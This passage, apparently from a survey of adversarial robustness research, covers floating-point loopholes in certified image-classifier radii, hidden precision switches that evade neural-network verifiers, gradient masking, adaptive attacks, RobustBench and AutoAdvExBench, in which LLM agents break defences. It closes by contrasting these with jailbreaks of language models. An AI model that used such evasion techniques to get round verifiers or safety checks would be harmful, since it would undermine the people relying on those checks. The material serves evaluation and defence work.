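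The estimate of L is another weak point. Many programs use the power method, which approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below. If it stops early, the estimate of L is too small and the certified radius is too large. For example, if the true L is 1.1 and the program uses 1.0, an image with a certified radius of 0.50 should have only 0.45. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

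LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic throughout training. If each of its 32 blocks stretched distances by 0.1% too much, the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial images in the thin shell between the true radius and the computed one. Their attack moves the image towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tries many nearby floating-point values. It would never succeed if the certificates were correct, but it succeeded on more than half of the images for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier trained on MNIST and up to 15% for an MNIST neural network.

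These figures count an image as inside the ball if its distance, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is within the radius. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance to be within the radius, the success rates fell but stayed above zero.

Some of these images are inside the computed radius by a margin that first appears in the thirteenth decimal place. They disprove the stated guarantee, but would make little difference to a defender whose certified radius is well above the attacker's limit. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a sound repair, because the rounding error depends on the number of pixels and operations. Jin and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even after the radius was reduced by 0.1. Their repair uses interval arithmetic, as IBP does, but rounds both ends of every range outwards and reports the lower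 end of the range for the radius.

That repair protects the calculation of the certificate, but the network in use can also differ from the one in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that floating-point sums depend on precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers, because the 1 is lost in rounding.

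They built this sum into an MNIST network as a hidden switch. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another version detected the order of addition. On one GPU, it scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, the basis of the VNN-COMP winner α,β-CROWN. All eight detected the easiest version of the order switch but missed the precision switch and the hardest version of the order switch. That hardest version did not activate in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. These attacks also require someone to plant the switch in the network, so they are most relevant to a user who verifies a model from an untrusted supplier.

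Jia and Rinard had already used rounding to mislead verifiers in 2020. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. The new switches, which are based on the order of addition, work even when the precision is the same. Jin and colleagues' attack works on unmodified networks and images, so it needs no planted switch.

Smoothing avoids part of this problem. Its theorem allows the original classifier to be any function, even a random one, so rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the certificate if the certificate and the prediction are both computed with the deployed network. But the theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate, so it still does not apply exactly.

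Szász and colleagues conclude that a sound verifier needs strong assumptions about the computing environment. Making the verifier's arithmetic more exact is not enough, because its proofs would then apply to a more exact computation than the one the deployed network performs. If the deployed system always adds numbers in the same order, interval bounds computed in that order, with the same precision and rounding, will contain its actual outputs. Szász and colleagues do not provide such a verifier, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic as another possible approach, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

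## Measuring a model's robustness

Most published defences have no certificates. The evidence for them is that certain attacks failed, which means little unless the defender defined beforehand what counts as a successful attack.

### A claim that an experiment could refute

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. They argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivial to falsify.

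A claim that a classifier resists "small changes" cannot be tested unless "small" is defined. Whenever someone finds an altered image that fools the classifier, its designer can reply that the change was not small. A claim that it resists all changes is false for any useful classifier, which must change its answer when a picture of a cat is replaced with one of a dog.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a claim that avoids both problems: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. To refute it, an attacker has to bring accuracy below 90% using only perturbations within that bound.

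The attacker must also stay within the stated set of perturbations. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defender claims robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ size below 0.1 do not break the defence. On CIFAR-10 such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 5.5, far outside the claimed radius. Carlini and colleagues still consider these examples useful, because such examples suggest that the defence has limited value in practice.

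The threat model also binds the defender, who cannot shrink the set of allowed perturbations after an attack succeeds or limit how much computation the attacker uses. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues write that if finding adversarial examples takes ten seconds for one defence and one second for another, the first defence is not more robust.

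All this applies even when no one expects a real attacker. Some researchers use attacks to look for rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### Two bounds on the same number

When certificates and attacks use the same perturbation sets and the same test images, they bracket robust accuracy:

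certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Melis and colleagues report both ends of the range for the networks they trained with AD-CERT, which combines IBP with a PGD-trained teacher. The radii are ℓ∞ distances, and the other figures are percentages of test images.

| Dataset and radius | Certified | Correct after AutoAttack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98 | 94.64 | 0.66 |
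| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84 | 36.69 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19 | 31.14 | 2.95 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only 85 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. A better attack could lower the upper bound and a longer verification run could raise the lower bound, but robust accuracy will stay between the current bounds. If the verifier is correct, no future attack within that radius will push accuracy on the test images below 35.84%. Carlini and colleagues point out that such certificates do not cover other images.

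The teacher network scored 41.99% under AutoAttack but gained no certificates. It may well be more robust than the certified network, but the interval containing its true robust accuracy is too wide to prove this.

A paper can report both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy without giving an interval, because the bounds may apply to different radii. For one CIFAR-10 network, Chiron and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 63.06%, which is a lower bound, and an accuracy of 53.04% under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound. The lower bound can exceed the upper one because the certificates use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, and the attack uses 0.5. Each radius is customary in its own research community.

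### AutoAttack as the minimum test

An evaluation begins by fixing the set: the norm, the radius and the pixel range. The next step is usually AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that results from ordinary PGD depended heavily on the step size and the loss, which each team chose for itself. AutoAttack fixes these choices in advance. It runs four attacks:

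- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time going back to the best image so far.
- APGD with a margin-based loss searches in the same way, but aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. It succeeds if that perturbation is within the radius.
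- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.

The second loss is there because rounding error can make cross-entropy fail. In the earlier example, "cat" scored 5.0 and "dog" 3.2, a margin of 1.8. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier gives the same answers, but the margin becomes 180. The probability of "dog" falls to about 10^−78, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

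Croce and Hein avoid this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the third-highest score was 1.0, the result is 1.8/4.0 = 0.45. Multiplying every score by 100 gives 180/400, which is still 0.45.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, and for networks from four other teams, led by Atzmon, Pang, Chan and Xiao. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 or 0.031, and the figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

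| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

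On Carmon's network the three gradient-based attacks agree to within about two percentage points, but on the other networks they differ widely. Testing Pang's network with only the cross-entropy attack would have given a robust accuracy of 89%, when its robust accuracy is zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao's network, so the accuracy under that attack is 79.28%, the same as on clean images. Combining the attacks gives a lower robust accuracy for that network than any single attack does, because the attacks succeeded on different images.

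Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

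### Gradient masking and its signs

A defence masks its gradients when they no longer help an attacker find adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues note that this can make gradient attacks fail without reducing the space of adversarial perturbations. The multiplied scores above are a simple case. Athalye and colleagues describe three others that follow from a defence's design: steps with no usable derivative, random steps that change the gradient on every run, and very long computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

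They list five signs that an evaluation has fallen for masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples in a ball where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger radius does not raise the success rate.

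Each sign shows that the attacks are not finding the worst image in the set, because a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and a ball of radius 16/255 contains the whole ball of radius 8/255. Three of the networks in the table show the second sign. Square Attack did better than all three gradient-based attacks on Xiao's network, and far better than the cross-entropy attack on Atzmon's and Pang's.

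Carlini and colleagues also give limits that no classifier can exceed. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture grey, accuracy above random guessing means the test has gone wrong. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can be robust on most digits at distances above 9.

Passing these checks is only weak evidence that no stronger attack exists, although a sign of masking is good evidence that one does. Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case of masking, yet other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, that the list is not a conclusive test.

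### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues drew up their list while studying nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, all within the threat model stated in the original paper. The researchers stress this because imperceptible adversarial examples outside the stated set would often have been easy to find, but would not have disproved the claims.

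One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, much as a thermometer shows temperature by the height of its column. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031.

The paper that proposed the encoding included a warning sign: a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made for a different network, cut accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients and cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored about 50% at the same radius. The encoding had made the network less robust because the network had trained against an attack that could not find the harmful images in the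 allowed set.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack that accounted for many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so luck cannot explain the result.

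The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. The two defences that did not mask gradients were adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had defined it, and a closely related method. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either.

### Attacks designed for one defence

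Since masking can take many forms, the evaluation next uses an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who does not know the defence exists. *VoteAlign*'s detector does not meet this standard because it was tested only with attacks on the classifier behind it.

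A threat model can allow a defender to keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions if their distribution is public. A fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing actual outputs with expected ones.

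By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether these evaluations were reliable. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and attacked each one under the norm for which its designers had claimed robustness. All thirteen fell well short of their reported accuracy, and most were no more robust than an undefended network.

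The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The earlier evaluations had failed for several reasons:

- Some teams reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without adapting it to the new one.
- Some attacks left out part of the defence, such as a step that processes the image first.
- Some maximised a loss whose highest point need not be an adversarial example, so even a perfect search could have failed.
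- Some defences included adversarial training with a weak attack, and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences by hand, so their result does not show that every defence of the period was broken. But they settled on the list before running the attacks and reported every outcome. They also contacted the designers of each defence, and all but one team replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

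No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is automated, so it can only complement an adaptive attack. If it breaks a defence, the evaluation can stop, but if it fails, someone still has to study the defence and try to break it.

The cycle has continued since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but that its protection does not transfer from one threat model to another.

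### Checking the images and stating the set

Before anyone reports a successful attack, a program should check that every adversarial image is within the radius and the pixel range. The check should use the final images, after any rounding or conversion, because these are what the classifier would receive.

Small differences in the stated radius can matter. Some papers use 8/255, which is about 0.0314, and others round it to 0.031. For an attack that can choose any real pixel value, the difference is about 1%. If the attacker must submit ordinary image files, a limit of 0.031 allows a change of only seven levels out of 255, because eight would exceed it.

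The radius must be reported with the pixel scale. A limit of 0.031 means about eight levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only four if they run from −1 to 1, as in some programs. Definitions of distance also vary. For one of the 2018 defences, Athalye and colleagues state the same limit as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and as a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.01, the measure the defence's designers had used.

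Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report clean accuracy, the attacks used and all their settings. They suggest doubling the number of attack steps to confirm that the attack's success rate does not rise. If a defence can refuse to classify suspicious images, they also ask how many clean images it refuses, since a classifier could avoid all mistakes by refusing every image.

Many evaluations use 1,000 test images to save time. At an accuracy near 50%, this gives a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, so a one-point lead over an accuracy measured on a different sample could easily be due to chance.

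### One radius or a whole curve

Evaluating a classifier at a perturbation radius of 8/255 does not measure its robust accuracy at 4/255 or 12/255. A robustness curve gives robust accuracy at every radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* builds such curves from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel each image. Robust accuracy at any radius is then the share of images for which the smallest perturbation found is larger than that radius. An attack with a fixed radius, such as AutoAttack, would have to run again for each point on the curve.

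Suppose two networks, A and B, classify five test images correctly, and the attacks find these smallest distances:

| Network | Smallest distances, in units of 1/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 10, 10, 1 | 80% | 0% | 7.8 |
| B | 3, 6, 14, 16, 20 | 60% | 60% | 11.8 |

Model A is more robust at the usual radius, but an attacker allowed a radius 50% larger can fool it on every image. A designer who tunes a defence for 8/255 can unintentionally produce a curve like A's.

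*Adversarial Frontiers* found such reversals among 30 published networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. As the radius varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞. The paper reports only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves cross above the usual radius, so most of the reordering under that norm presumably happens at smaller radii.

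It also compares its groups of attacks with AutoAttack on 13 networks that were not used to choose the groups. The score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest distances found by a large pool of attacks. With a budget of 12,000 passes through the network per image, the new groups matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞, but their lead under ℓ∞ was always less than one percentage point.

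The comparison favours the new groups in two ways. The groups come from the same pool that sets the standard, unlike AutoAttack. The researchers also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between points at about ten radii. Where the true curve dips below these lines, the estimate makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

Curves are harder to rank than single numbers, so *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes an index that needs no chosen radius. The index is the area under a network's curve divided by the area for a hypothetical network that matches the best real one on each image. The area under a curve equals the mean distance. In the example, the best distances are 9, 9, 14, 16 and 20, with a mean of 13.6, so A scores 7.8/13.6, or 0.57, and B scores 0.87.

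The index depends on which networks are compared, as the paper acknowledges, so adding a strong new one can lower the others' scores. It also rewards robustness at every radius up to the largest that any of the networks withstands, even where an attacker could change what the picture shows. A defender who knows that the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255 should choose A, despite its lower index. When the limit is uncertain, the curve is more useful than either number, but it still requires a choice of norm, and each point on it refers to an exactly defined set of allowed changes.

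### Letting a program judge the attack

A stated set of allowed perturbations also lets a program check whether an attack has worked. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to test whether AI agents built on large language models can break published defences without human help. An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on the perturbation, which is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It has to return 1,000 altered images. A program can check that each one is within the limit and compute the classifier's accuracy on them. Without an exact limit, people would have to judge 1,000 images for every attempt.

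To build the benchmark, the researchers searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. They selected 211 varied defences with public code and got 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course for comparison. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

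In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the main agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real-world defences, of which the best agent broke 21%. In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences. A combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The results already weaken the 2020 conclusion that no one can automate adaptive attacks, at least for some defences.

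A low score does not mean the unbroken defences are robust. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that release.

Reducing a defence's accuracy below half of its clean accuracy also does not necessarily refute its designers' claim. Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Half of the clean accuracy is 43.57%, so an agent that did as well as AutoAttack would narrowly fail to "break" the network. A defence whose designers reported 40% robust accuracy and 90% clean accuracy would count as broken even if their claim was correct. The benchmark also applies its own radius to every defence, whatever radius its designers stated. To refute a particular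 claim, a program would have to use the set and the accuracy stated in that claim, which it can do just as easily.

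## Comparing defences over the years

By 2020 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that fixes the test images, the perturbation sets and the attack to make results comparable.

### What the leaderboard fixes

The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The attacker can change an image within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the two CIFAR datasets, and within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these radii from earlier work, where they were chosen so that every allowed image should keep its true class. They test each network against the set of perturbations it was trained to resist. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for testing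 networks against other sets of perturbations and for averaging over attacks instead of counting the worst.

RobustBench's maintainers flag even small departures from the stated perturbation set. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, they attach a note to seven entries whose designers used a radius of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

The maintainers run the standard attack, AutoAttack, independently of the defence's designers. The designers must publish a paper and normally provide the trained weights. An earlier site relied on volunteers to attack the defences it listed, but too few came forward.

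Three restrictions keep out defences that AutoAttack cannot measure reliably:

- The network must have non-zero gradients in general. If rounding or a similar step removes them, only weaker attacks without gradients still work, or someone has to design an attack by hand.
- The network must give the same output every time it sees the same image. Random steps make gradients noisy, and they also change what robust accuracy means, because one image can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
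- The network must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impossible.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules bias the list, since a defence could break one and still be robust. They chose to measure fewer defences reliably, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a standard test for the rest. Certified networks may enter, but the leaderboard ranks them by their accuracy under attack.

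AutoAttack can still be too weak for a network that follows the rules. The network by Xiao's team from the previous section had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but running the gradient-free Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut this to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, the lowest result from any attack so far.

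### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table lists scores on the fixed test from 2018 to 2024. It starts with the network of Mądry and colleagues, continues with networks from teams led by Zhang, Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang, Peng and Bartoldson, and ends with MeanSparse, by Amini's team. All figures are percentages from RobustBench for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The numbers in an architecture's name give its depth and relative width.

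| Network | Additional training images | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Zhang, 2019 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Carmon, 2019 | Real | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Gowal, 2020 | Real | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | Real | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
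| Wang, 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Peng, 2023 | 50 million generated | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | As Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16, modified | 93.60 | 73.10 |

Zhang's team gained nine points on the same architecture with a new training loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Most of the later gains came from more images and larger networks. Gowal's team trained one architecture with and without additional photographs and reached 65.87% and 57.14%, so the photographs added almost nine points.

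Images from a generative model later replaced the photographs. In 2021 Rebuffi's team reached 64.20% with a million generated images, compared with 66.56% with real ones. By 2023 Wang's team had passed both figures using 50 million images from a better generator.

A third set of entries shows the effect of network size alone. Gowal's team trained three networks with the same 100 million generated images, and the networks scored 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, from smallest to largest. Every network in the table was still trained with a method derived from PGD training.

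Several sources give a higher record than the table does. MeanSparse is a step that designers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Adding it to Bartoldson's network raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack reduced the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's score. The attack computes gradients through an approximation of the step, much as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding in 2018.

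When the designers added MeanSparse to Peng's network, the score likewise rose from 71.07% to 72.08% and then fell to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again below the unmodified network. AutoAttack's automatic warning flagged none of these cases. The 2024 record on CIFAR-10 is therefore 73.71%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 62.12% as the highest AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, from a network with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network also uses MeanSparse. Adaptive attacks lowered the scores of its CIFAR counterparts by two to three points, so the ImageNet figure may be too high as well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 62.3% for a network of the same type without MeanSparse, measured on a sample of 1,000 images with a margin of error of about three points.

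### A scaling law for robustness

If data and size drive the gains, it should be possible to predict how far they will go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. Their images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a standard score that compares generated pictures statistically with real ones and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted this formula to the loss under attack:

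loss = A/N^a + B(1 + F)^s/D^b + E(1 + F)^t.

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third term is a floor that more parameters or images cannot lower. Better generated images lower it from about 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 to 0.48 for perfect images. The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings left out of the fit.

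The formula also gives the best way to divide computation between network size and training images. The best number of parameters grows roughly as the amount of computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as the amount of computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, a designer should use about nine times as many parameters and eleven times as many images. By this standard, Wang's network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, gave it more images, and reached 71.59% instead of 70.69%. Their best network used more computation.

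The floor implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times as many operations as they used for their best network.

An extrapolation over nine powers of ten is fragile. The prediction also applies only to the kind of network and training method tested. Zhang's change of loss in 2019, for example, brought a gain that no scaling law fitted to Mądry's method would have predicted. The estimate is better evidence that scaling up the same method will be impractical than that 90% is a true limit.

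### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the floor came from the perturbation set itself. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images, then the clean originals, and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

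The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. Each did at least 21% worse on these than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, so an attacked horse might look like another animal. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

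This contradicts the assumption that every image within 8/255 of a picture, the customary radius, keeps that picture's true class. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 pictures do not rule out the invalid images, because these lie between the pictures in the collection. A network could score above the ceiling only by assigning labels that no longer match what people see.

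Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The 727 invalid images come from an attack on one network, and an attack on another could make different images invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

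The human test was small, and all three raters belonged to the research team. The images were designed to fool a network, and an attacker who targeted people directly might do better. The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. The count of 727 is more reliable because it depends only on the raters' answers, and the counting rule gives each image the benefit of the doubt.

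Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid images. No one has a formula for validity, so for now people would have to judge each image. This would remove the quick test of whether an image is in the allowed set, which a leaderboard needs.

### Signs of a plateau

In 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. He found that the newest entry on any of the four leaderboards he studied was from 2024. Wang's 2023 network still leads on CIFAR-100. Between 2021 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 score rose by about seven points, while the number of additional training images reached 300 million.

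A list may also have no new entries because people have stopped submitting. Many researchers moved to language models in those years, and few university groups can afford to train on hundreds of millions of images. Researchers are still working on training methods that need less compute, and they test them under the same protocol. For example, Pan's repair for catastrophic overfitting beat the strongest published fast method by 0.46 points on a small network. The record has clearly stalled. The scaling law and the invalid images make it likely that the compute required and the choice of set are part of the reason, but they cannot show how much a new idea would add.

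### What a robust score leaves out

A ranking by robust accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy a defence loses on ordinary images. Two adjacent entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking have robust accuracies of 66.56% and 66.10%, but their clean accuracies, measured on ordinary images, are 92.23% and 88.74%. Papers usually report both robust and clean accuracy but seldom give an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison.

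Bunzel made that comparison for 186 robust networks. The table shows their average clean accuracy and how many percentage points lower it is than the accuracy of two kinds of ordinary network.

| Images and radius | Average clean accuracy (%) | Below the best ordinary network | Below the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 3.50 |
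| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary networks also differ in design and training data. The best one on ImageNet, CoCa, is a large model trained on pictures and text. The last column is still approximate, because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture of about half of the networks and used a related architecture instead. Among the exact matches, the average gaps range from 4 to 14 points.

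The leading robust networks lose less accuracy on clean images than the average, but the loss is still noticeable. Bartoldson's network misclassifies 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%. The smallest gap in clean accuracy on that leaderboard is 4.27 points, achieved by combining a robust network with an ordinary one.

In 2020 Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks gave confidence scores that were too low. On average, their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, though rescaling the scores removed much of the difference.

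### The contrast with language models

The results from 44% to 74% can be compared because the set of allowed perturbations, the attacker's goal and the test images stayed the same for six years. Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against large language models has no such basis for comparison, and that its progress has become hard to track. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse.

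An image attack succeeds if the perturbation is within the radius and the output is wrong, and a program can check both. A jailbreak may use any text, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Some attackers may even retrain the model. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, and that judge makes mistakes and can itself be attacked.

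Searching for attacks is also harder. Text changes in whole words or word pieces, so gradients help less than with pixels. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which people found better jailbreaks than programs did. Without a strong automatic search, a defender cannot train against the worst case. Companies also change many leading models behind their interfaces without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test.

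Rando and colleagues think that scientific understanding needs narrower problems with formal definitions, though they accept that showing a real danger is valuable even when no one can measure it exactly. They are responding to the view that the field has matured, since small perturbations were only ever a practice problem and researchers now work on real attacks.

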